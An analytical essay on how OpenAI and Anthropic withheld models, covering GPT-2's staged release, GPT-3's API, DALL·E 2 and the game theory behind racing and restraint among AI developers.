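# Iterative Deployment and the Race to the Top: What OpenAI and Anthropic Concluded from Withholding Models

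## Withholding, racing and the two doctrines

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Both are part of the frontier, a term for the most capable AI models of a given time and the companies that build them. Both have also finished a model and then withheld it from the public, fearing what people might do with it or what its release might lead to. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which it released in stages over nine months. Anthropic did it in 2022 with the first Claude, a chatbot it held back in the months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

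OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a doctrine about how to build a risky technology among competitors, and each defends it partly by pointing to experiences with withholding models. Those defenses are hard to judge because "holding back a model" can refer to very different acts.

### What a developer can hold back, and from whom

Withholding means keeping a trained model from outsiders, or giving it only to a chosen few, for safety reasons. The most sensitive part is usually the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its maker, who cannot get them back. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of the image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing its weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

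Solaiman arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale with six levels. A fully closed system stays inside the company. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or chat window. An API lets customers build on a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. A downloadable model includes its weights but may not include its training data, and a fully open one includes everything. The remaining level, staged release, fits the scale less neatly because it describes a schedule more than a degree of access. In 2019 it meant publishing ever larger versions of a model, with time between them to look for harm. The term now also covers widening access to one model step by step.

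A company that lets nobody use its model must still decide how much to reveal about it. It can demonstrate the model with examples it chooses (Solaiman mentions image generators whose makers showed only animals or human silhouettes). It can publish a paper, announce only that the model exists, or limit that knowledge to a small group of its own staff. Even knowing that a model exists helps imitators. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it released a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. By the end of that year, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) had concluded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the release, that secrecy no longer offered protection because motivated people could reproduce what OpenAI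 had withheld.

OpenAI has also varied who gets access to its models. It gave a few research partners access to the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company foresaw limiting some future models to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI went further and paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The pause is related to withholding but is not withholding in the strict sense, because it shut out insiders.

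Who receives a model can matter more than whether it is released or kept secret. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws in which a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Public release gives both sides the new model and a full embargo leaves both with the old one, so the slower defender gets no head start either way. Giving the model to defenders first provides that head start, and in the paper's calculations it served both the defender and the developer best. A panel of language models estimated what each model could do, so the figures deserve less trust than the reasoning.

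Outsiders cannot infer the motive from any of these acts. Solaiman notes that developers also withhold code and training details to protect their intellectual property or their lead.

### The two doctrines

OpenAI's principle is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems early and learning from their use how to make the next one safe. This fits what OpenAI calls a continuous view of progress, in which AI advances by many comparable steps, so today's system is good practice for tomorrow's. OpenAI says that at the time of GPT-2 it held the discontinuous view, in which a sudden leap lies ahead and earlier systems are poor preparation for it.

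Anthropic's theory, the race to the top, is that rivals will copy the safety practices of a company that succeeds while acting responsibly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names three channels for this: published safety techniques, job candidates who prefer a careful employer, and better-informed public oversight. He adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic hoped, for example, that other companies would match its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, which links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they require.

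### The race as a two-player game

Both doctrines reflect a worry that OpenAI's own researchers set out early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that when one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its chance of finishing first rises and its rivals' chances fall, which gives them a reason to cut safety spending too. In this race to the bottom, each developer cuts safety work because it expects its rivals to do so.

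A two-player game can express this logic precisely. Companies A and B have each finished a powerful model, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to withhold or release it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented and represent everything a company values, including money.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
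| **A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. A does better by releasing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two robbers to confess against each other.

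Trust alone does not give the players a reason to hold back. If A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A, and releasing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Releasing is therefore better by 1 + *p*. This margin is widest when A is certain that B will hold back, because A is then sure of getting 5 by releasing.

Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, because releasing is better whatever the other does. But the argument holds only if each player prefers releasing alone to joint restraint, joint restraint to joint release, and joint release to holding back alone.

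That order is an assumption, and other researchers have made different ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn only 1 each. Mutual caution is better for both only if the maximum risk of disaster from reckless play exceeds about 13 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk is lower can accept the whole description of the race and still deny that it is a dilemma.

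The 5 and the 0 also depend on a reward for being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may not exist, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that their analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios. The table also leaves out the public. A price war has the same structure for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers. A race on safety is different only if it also harms people outside the companies.

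The table describes a single round with no enforceable agreement, but frontier companies face this choice again with every new model. Suppose each company holds back until the other releases, and after that never holds back again. If the chance of a further round is always *d*, a company that keeps holding back can expect a total of 3/(1 − *d*), while one that releases now can expect 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), because it gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later round. Holding back is at least as good once *d* reaches one half. Askell and colleagues warn that one-round games make the prospects for cooperation look too bleak, though they add that very fast progress would make the real race more like a single round. Restraint in repeated rounds also requires each company to see what the other has done, and with six levels of access and any number of private arrangements, there may be no clear line between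 holding back and releasing.

An enforced agreement would change the game more directly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support an international framework for slowing development, arguing that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported the petition in these terms.

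In the table, release is the careless move. Under OpenAI's doctrine, developers learn to make the next system safe by releasing the current one. If that is right, joint release could be worth more than joint restraint, and there would be no dilemma. Anthropic accepts that release is dangerous and hopes to change the payoffs. In 2024 Amodei compared the decision to hold back Claude to a prisoner's dilemma and said he wanted to "change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma", as Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for TIME.

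Suppose customers and recruits turn away from a company that releases while its rival holds back, so that its payoff in the table drops from 5 to 2. Each company now does best by doing what its rival does. If the rival holds back, holding back is better (3 against 2), and if the rival releases, releasing is still better (1 against 0). Holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, so the decision now depends on how much each company trusts the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. Choosing between the two games means making an assumption about how strongly the market rewards releasing.

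### A shared origin

The people who drew these different conclusions once worked together at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was earlier OpenAI's vice president of research. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*, he set the overall research direction there and led the efforts to build GPT-2. He, his sister Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark are all named on the 2019 announcement that OpenAI would not release the full model. Daniela Amodei and Clark both later co-founded Anthropic. Clark and Amanda Askell co-wrote the report on GPT-2's release, and Askell, lead author of the paper on cooperation, later joined Anthropic too.

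In late 2020, Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI, and they founded Anthropic early the next year. Perrigo counts seven more OpenAI employees who followed soon after. Amodei attributed the departure to trust and shared values among the founders. One person who had spoken with him at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

This history complicates the use of GPT-2 as evidence. Several of Anthropic's founders had helped withhold GPT-2 before they faced the same choice with Claude, so the two decisions are not independent. OpenAI is now interpreting a decision made largely by people who have since left the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2.

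### Three questions for every case

The GPT-2 report is a good model for describing what was observed without claiming more than the evidence supports. OpenAI's staff watched public forums and found people discussing misuse but no evidence of direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues added that this did not rule misuse out, since state-backed groups are hard to monitor.

If no harm follows a cautious release, the caution may have worked, or the model may have been harmless all along. A company's motives can also be explained in more than one way. Many people concerned with AI safety took the withholding of Claude as a costly signal, an act that credibly shows an intention because someone without that intention would not accept the loss. That reading depends on what the company expected to lose when it decided, not on what it turned out to lose. The opposite suspicion is rationalization, which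 means giving a reason for a choice made on other grounds. A company under pressure to sell has an obvious motive to conclude that selling is safe. That motive is a reason to examine the company's argument more closely, but it does not refute the argument.

To say that a release taught a company something, or that a delay protected the public, is to make a claim about what would have happened had the developer chosen otherwise. Nobody can rerun 2019 or 2022, so the comparison has to come from argument, similar cases or modeling. It is easy to make iterative deployment look good by comparing it with permanent secrecy, or withholding by comparing it with publishing the weights on the first day. The harder comparison is with the options in between, such as a few months of access for outside testers or, as in the work of Landolt and colleagues, for defenders alone.

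## GPT-2 in 2019: a language model released in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could continue an opening sentence coherently for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text about half the time, and OpenAI noted that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

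OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse and fakes, and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first so that the field would have time to discuss the implications of such models.

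### Why OpenAI held the model back

Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the fullest account from outside the company. It draws on interviews with OpenAI staff and with researchers who copied or criticized GPT-2. Most of the interviewees appear under pseudonyms. A senior OpenAI employee, "Cameron", said that colleagues tried out the model during 2018 and that some urged the company not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The results were good on the first attempt, and they alarmed people when Cameron posted them inside the company.

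OpenAI had motives besides the fear of misuse. Cameron and a second member of the policy team told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. They expected progress to speed up and wanted AI researchers to get used to withholding models before it became urgent. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related system and mentioned that it might generate long, realistic articles. Cameron assumed that Google would release such a model in the ordinary way, and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

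The symbolic motive complicates the use of GPT-2 as evidence. A company can sensibly set a precedent with a fairly harmless model, so even if GPT-2 was harmless, that would not prove the staged release was a mistake. But a company that wants to set a precedent also has a reason to describe its model as dangerous, because it needs a justification for holding the model back.

### Four releases and the work between them

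In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, without mentioning four stages. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review reported.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a basic detector |
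| August | 774 million | 50% | A contract for sharing models with researchers, and a report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and a summary of known biases |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI intended each model to show how risky the next one might be. When deciding on the May release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help that took, what misuse it could see or infer, and how soon others would publish something similar. The last factor mattered from the start. OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the May version, so withholding it would have offered little protection.

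Between stages, OpenAI gave four universities access to larger versions under contract. Cornell studied whether people believed GPT-2's articles, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognize GPT-2's writing after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts).

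OpenAI also talked to other developers. In March it helped the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil society groups, host a dinner on whether laboratories should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests did not agree on this. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI said these conversations were awkward because they involved talking candidly about unreleased systems and because it was often unclear whom to call.

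Solaiman and colleagues published the first version of their report on the release in August and revised it in November. They judged staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. But Cameron told Shevlane that in April a colleague inside the company had pointed out how far OpenAI was from having enough research to make good decisions.

### Would readers believe it?

The Cornell experiments produced the most concrete evidence on the feared harm. For *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times story about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They recruited about 500 readers for each of three model sizes through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each reader saw one text and rated it on a four-point scale from "very credible"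 to "not at all credible".

In August, OpenAI cited results in which 72 percent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for the real one, and called the synthetic text almost as convincing. The results support that description only weakly. In the first round, 125 people read each text. If both percentages come from groups of that size, sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere between about 1 and 21 points.

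According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the researchers also threw out generated texts with bad grammar, false facts or wandering subjects and kept the most convincing. One rejected text moved from Kim Jong Un to Easter cake. Every synthetic article opened with genuine sentences from the Times. They did this to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time. In *Not Your Father's Bots*, an article that Majalla reprinted, Kreps and McCain argued that the reader only has to absorb the opening, which a person writes, and find the rest plausible.

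The Cornell experiment measured a person working with GPT-2, which is a fair model of how a disinformation campaign might work. But because it compared GPT-2's articles with New York Times articles, it left open how much GPT-2 added. Answering that would require comparing the same propagandist with and without the model and counting the hours each article took.

People can also believe an article without being influenced by it, and Kreps and colleagues found that reading the articles did little to change people's views on policy. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain thought this less reassuring than it sounds, because Russia's campaign around the 2016 election was meant to harden existing divisions, and a flood of dubious articles might make citizens stop listening. They welcomed OpenAI's delay for that reason. Both harms are plausible, but an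 experiment in which each person reads a single article would be unlikely to detect either.

Before the last release, the Cornell team also had people score GPT-2's text for credibility out of 10. OpenAI reported 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The last step added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before it, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. A measurement taken between stages had informed a release decision, as staged release was supposed to allow. By contrast, in August OpenAI had released the 774-million version in the same post in which it said the credibility research made it more cautious about releasing language models.

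Kreps and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had given them early access under a confidentiality agreement and that one of them, Brundage, worked there. OpenAI was therefore judging its release partly on research that one of its employees had co-written.

### Could software recognize it?

Releasing GPT-2 would matter less if websites could reliably detect its writing and filter it out. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. OpenAI's own methods reached the low to mid-90s, and they did worse on fine-tuned versions of the model. In November OpenAI published a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output.

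An accuracy of 95 percent was too low because most of the articles a detector flagged could be genuine. Suppose that machines wrote 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website, and that the detector is wrong about 5 percent of each kind. It would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written articles but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so fewer than one in six flagged articles would be machine-written. With an accuracy of 99.9 percent, the detector would catch nearly all the machine-written articles and wrongly flag about ten genuine ones.

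OpenAI reached the same conclusion and said that detection would also need human judgment, public education and data about where a text came from. It still released the detector, though it acknowledged that this could help people evade it. The Middlebury researchers showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism. Detectors did poorly on these texts too, although they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

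So nine months of delay did not produce a reliable technical defense. OpenAI released the full model without one.

### Copies, and restraint among the copiers

Other groups began making their own versions within months. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, started in April and in late May presented GROVER, a similar model designed to write fake news. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

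The GROVER team partly followed OpenAI's example. It kept the largest version off the internet, even though the lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought it was safe to release. He told Shevlane that he did not want to "rub people the wrong way". But the team published the code for training such a model, which OpenAI had not done, along with detectors of every size. It also sent the largest version to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers looked up their names on Google.

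In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent some 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing time donated by Google. His model later turned out to be much weaker than the original. Jack Clark, then head of OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained in detail how propagandists might use GPT-2. Leahy accepted the point but still leaned toward publishing. Then he spoke with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that works on the safety of far more powerful AI. The researcher thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that OpenAI had tried to make caution normal before it really mattered and that Leahy would be undermining the attempt. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model to himself.

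Leahy had never worked with this kind of model before, so his project shows how low the barrier was. He changed his mind because of the symbolic case for withholding, which OpenAI had barely made in public. The official case, that the model was dangerous, had failed to persuade him.

Not every developer held back. On August 20, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released one. On standard tests it was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million version. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing time from Google, most of it on failed attempts, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could repeat the work for less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Critics had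 cited the difficulty of steering GPT-2 as a reason not to worry about it, but users could control CTRL's style and subject much more easily. GROVER's makers then released their largest version as well, arguing that it could do little harm with so many similar models available.

Google was generous partly for commercial reasons. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a while it was much easier to train models like GPT-2 on Google's chips than on Nvidia's, and that Google wanted published work to demonstrate this. Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Nvidia responded in August with its own code for training such models and an 8.3-billion-parameter example, but did not release the model's weights.

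Shevlane calls staged release a partial success, estimating that it kept a model like the full GPT-2 out of a malicious user's hands for four to seven months. The Brown copy came a little over six months after the announcement. For about the next ten weeks, OpenAI was still withholding the full model, although anyone could download a slightly worse version. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Cameron conceded that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to publish.

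A surprising number of organizations held back. Hugging Face, then a small chatbot company strongly committed to open software, said it would not publish a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter model. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard kept a 1.4-billion-parameter model private. In early 2020, Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion.

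Few of them seem to have shared OpenAI's fears. AI21 wrote that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news and that it was following OpenAI out of respect for colleagues. Someone at Hugging Face, who expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway, told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI. Cameron attributed Nvidia's and Microsoft's decisions to the new controversy around text generators. Shevlane adds that companies can block a paper in internal review, while universities have little power over what their researchers publish. This mostly fits what happened in 2019, although Salesforce, a company, did release its model.

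This is evidence that one developer's caution can spread without an agreement or a law, but it comes from an easy case. OpenAI itself had no commercial product until June 2020, and a company that kept a text generator private for a few months in 2019 gave up mostly publicity rather than sales.

### What critics said at the time

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists before other scientists could examine the model, and was raising money at the time. One researcher mocked the idea that a slightly better score on a standard test had made a language model dangerous. The test measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next word, and on a collection of Wikipedia articles GPT-2 had lowered the record only from 18.3 to 17.48. The joke left out a different test, which asks for the last word of a passage, where GPT-2 had lowered the record perplexity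 from 99 to 8.6.

Shevlane explains why OpenAI could hardly have avoided being accused of hype. Staged release makes sense only if a model can do something both risky and new, because withholding a widely available ability achieves nothing. A developer that wants to justify it must therefore say that its work is new, which sounds like boasting in a field where researchers care intensely about credit. An honest warning and a marketing campaign would have looked much the same, so the accusation is little help in telling which one this was.

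The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for release. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered a popular comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakes easier to produce without ruining society. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. On the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, a side it said had received too little careful thought, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

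Academics complained that OpenAI had shut them out. Apart from the chosen partners, university laboratories had the same access as the public. Zellers argued that this was dangerous, because researchers who could not study large models would have no defense when an adversary built one. As evidence he cited GROVER, a model his team had turned into a good detector of the fake news it generated.

OpenAI's policy team replied that the hardest questions were not technical. Machine learning researchers can help with detection but know little about how a government or an insurgent group would use automated text, so the company had turned to experts on disinformation. Shevlane also doubts that openness always favors the defense. Even a good detector helps only if websites pay to run it and readers care about the result.

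On access, though, events supported the critics. The University of Washington group asked for GPT-2 and was offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, with no weights and no way to change how it chose its words. The group found this inadequate for its research and built GROVER. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2, could not get it, and made a copy that they released publicly. By restricting access so tightly, OpenAI helped cause the copying it was trying to delay. A larger partnership program might have delayed the copies longer, although each additional set of weights shared would have increased the risk of a leak.

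### Why so little happened

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had still found only discussion of misuse, including for spam and phishing, and no code or instructions for it. OpenAI and Brundage later disagreed about what the episode had shown, and the lack of observed misuse could have more than one explanation.

Perhaps OpenAI overrated the danger. The 774-million-parameter version had been public since August 20, and readers found its text nearly as credible as the full model's. The Brown copy had been public since August 22. If spammers and propagandists had lacked only a good enough model, some sign of them should have appeared that autumn, but OpenAI saw none. The fear looked even stranger later, when *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at about $20.

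Clark later accepted part of this. In *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), he wrote of the "very confident claims" that he and his colleagues had made based on GPT-2. Willison quotes his comparison with financial markets, where a trader can be right about what will happen and still go broke waiting for it. Clark's lesson for policy, which *GPT2 five years on* quotes at greater length, was to prefer a few ideas that would be good in any future over a plan designed for one predicted danger. He admitted bad timing but left open whether the danger was imaginary. In 2019, OpenAI had expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

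It is also possible that the delay worked, but only if something that happened between February and November made the full model safer to publish. The detector is unlikely to have done so, given its accuracy. Public awareness is a more plausible explanation, since GPT-2 was in the news for months and OpenAI testified about synthetic media in Congress, but nobody measured whether readers became more skeptical. And if the delay had been preventing widespread abuse, some of that abuse should have followed the Brown release. The evidence that staged release protected the public in 2019 is therefore weak, though there is much better evidence that it changed how other developers behaved.

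The test may also have been too short and too small to be conclusive. The releases ran from February to November 2019, between the US midterms that had worried OpenAI's staff and the 2020 presidential election, so the period did not include the sort of event they feared most. OpenAI gave its verdict only ten or eleven weeks after the August releases, which left little time for anyone to build an operation and be caught. GPT-2 also ran on users' own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor it, which made the state-backed groups that worried Solaiman and colleagues even harder to spot.

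The last explanation is the hardest to dismiss, and it limits the other two. The 2019 record supports only the claim that withholding the full GPT-2 after August made little visible difference to misuse. It cannot show that publishing the full model in February would have been safe, because nobody tried it, and it is even weaker evidence about models that write better than GPT-2.

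## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: access sold, weights kept back

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the model's weights. Instead, it began offering access through an API, its first commercial product, on June 11, 2020. OpenAI later told a US government agency that it had felt confident enough to release GPT-2 in full because it saw no significant misuse. It did not reach the same conclusion about GPT-3, which outperformed earlier language models on standard tests.

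### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of the weights. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organizations except big companies could have used the weights, while a small business could afford the API. It was also hard to predict what people would do with GPT-3, so OpenAI wanted to be able to change or end their access if the uses were harmful.

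With an API, a customer sends a prompt from a registered account, OpenAI runs the model, and the customer gets only text. OpenAI can therefore see what people ask for, filter the answers, limit requests and close accounts. It can also replace a flawed model for every customer at once.

OpenAI used these powers heavily at first. It opened the API only as a private beta, and its staff reviewed each proposed application before it could go live. They asked who would use the application, how risky it was and how the customer planned to handle misuse. They worried most about applications that let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject, and preferred those that stuck to one topic, limited the length of the text or had a person check it. OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

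OpenAI also set up a program for academics. Early participants included the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, which had built GROVER. But OpenAI admitted very few researchers at first, out of tens of thousands of applicants, so the academics' complaint from 2019 still had some force.

OpenAI was open about its commercial motive, naming revenue first among its reasons. It is harder to tell how much the safety motive added, because all three reasons favored an API. The reviews and the waiting list are some evidence that it mattered, since they turned away or delayed paying customers, but a small company with limited staff and computing power might have needed a waiting list anyway.

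In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). The license would have been worth much less if anyone could download the model. Withholding GPT-2 in 2019 had earned OpenAI no money, but from 2020 on the company earned money by keeping its weights private, so withholding them could no longer serve as a costly signal of concern about safety. The restrictions on paying customers are better evidence of that concern.

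### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared the company's fears with its experience from almost two years of running the API. OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems mainly around the dangers that its staff and outside researchers had predicted. For GPT-3, the main one was misleading political content, especially in influence operations, which are organized campaigns to manipulate public opinion. For Codex, a related model that writes code, it was malware.

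OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected. Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it relaxed the limit for a few customers, it found that the limit had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to suspect that short posts spreading or boosting misleading content might be more dangerous than long articles. The Cornell experiments on GPT-2 had tested whole news articles, so they may have measured the less important risk.

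OpenAI also admitted some mistakes. While building GPT-3, it had thought of the model as an internal research project and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it would have for a product. It had reacted slowly to some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

This is better evidence than OpenAI ever had about GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence about the original fears. A state-backed group that wanted a few hundred plausible posts was harder to notice than a spammer who sent thousands of similar requests, and it had good reason to avoid a service that recorded its requests and asked about its plans. OpenAI did not publish counts of each kind of misuse, so outsiders could not tell how rare disinformation was, even among the cases OpenAI caught.

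The controls may also have prevented some of the harm that OpenAI had feared. If so, the small number of influence operations on the API supports supervised access but does not show that publishing the weights would have been safe. OpenAI said that its lessons applied mostly to models offered through an API, and that other developers should not necessarily follow the same approach.

By March 2022 this experience had led OpenAI to drop the waiting list, saying it was now more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI had also found that safety work could help its business. Customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, which grew out of research on long-term safety. But OpenAI warned that safety and profit would not always align, for instance when a more powerful model needed longer testing.

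### How long did it take others to catch up?

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier found that how quickly other developers obtained models like GPT-3 depended heavily on who they were.

Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. The first successful explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, presented in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. OPT-175B scored about 2 percent worse than GPT-3 on average, and Meta shared the weights with researchers who applied for them. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had also tried to reproduce GPT-3 but had not succeeded.

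Cottier concluded that computing power was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. OpenAI probably spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, though the figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. Two years later, Meta needed only about $6 million, because chips had become more efficient and other developers had published useful software and advice. The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 had appeared after only about six months.

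DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the engineers and the data. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably making them larger would improve them. They learned this from OpenAI's published results. Withholding the weights did not slow these rivals, because they could train their own models once they thought it worthwhile.

Withholding the weights did slow down everyone who could not afford to train a comparable model. If OpenAI had published them in 2020, anyone with suitable hardware could have run GPT-3 at once. Instead, outsiders waited about two years for OPT-175B and for BLOOM, a model of similar size whose weights anyone could download. Cottier estimated that it would cost about $160,000 to run BLOOM on rented computers for a year and generate as much text as 1 percent of all tweets, plus $250,000 for staff. So by the second half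 of 2022, a reasonably well-funded propagandist could run a model about the size of GPT-3 without OpenAI's permission.

Cottier thinks OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper itself for about four months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and that this slowed others significantly. He estimates that without the published research, another developer would have taken about six months (his range is one to 18) to discover either a model as good as GPT-3 or the pattern of predictable improvement behind it. He warns that many of his numbers are rough and generalized from a few cases. Still, his distinction between giving away a model and giving away the knowledge that it works is convincing. It creates a problem for a company that sells access, because the company can hardly sell a model without telling people what it can do, and publicity about GPT-3's abilities encouraged imitators more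 than anything else he studied.

### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In 2022 two companies released similar systems for generating images from written descriptions, but in very different ways. OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 in April to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. It then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. Jang, writing for the company, said it hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safety system.

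Early users rarely broke the rules. The Decoder reported about 450 violations in the first three million images, or one in every 6,700. But these users were few and had all agreed to OpenAI's content policy. By September, DALL·E users were making two million images a day, and the same rate would have meant 300 violations a day.

During the preview, OpenAI began rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures. It also made its filters more accurate and improved its monitoring. On July 20, *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that OpenAI would invite a million people from the waiting list and start charging for heavy use. In September, OpenAI opened the service to everyone. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credited "an iterative deployment approach" for the better safeguards.

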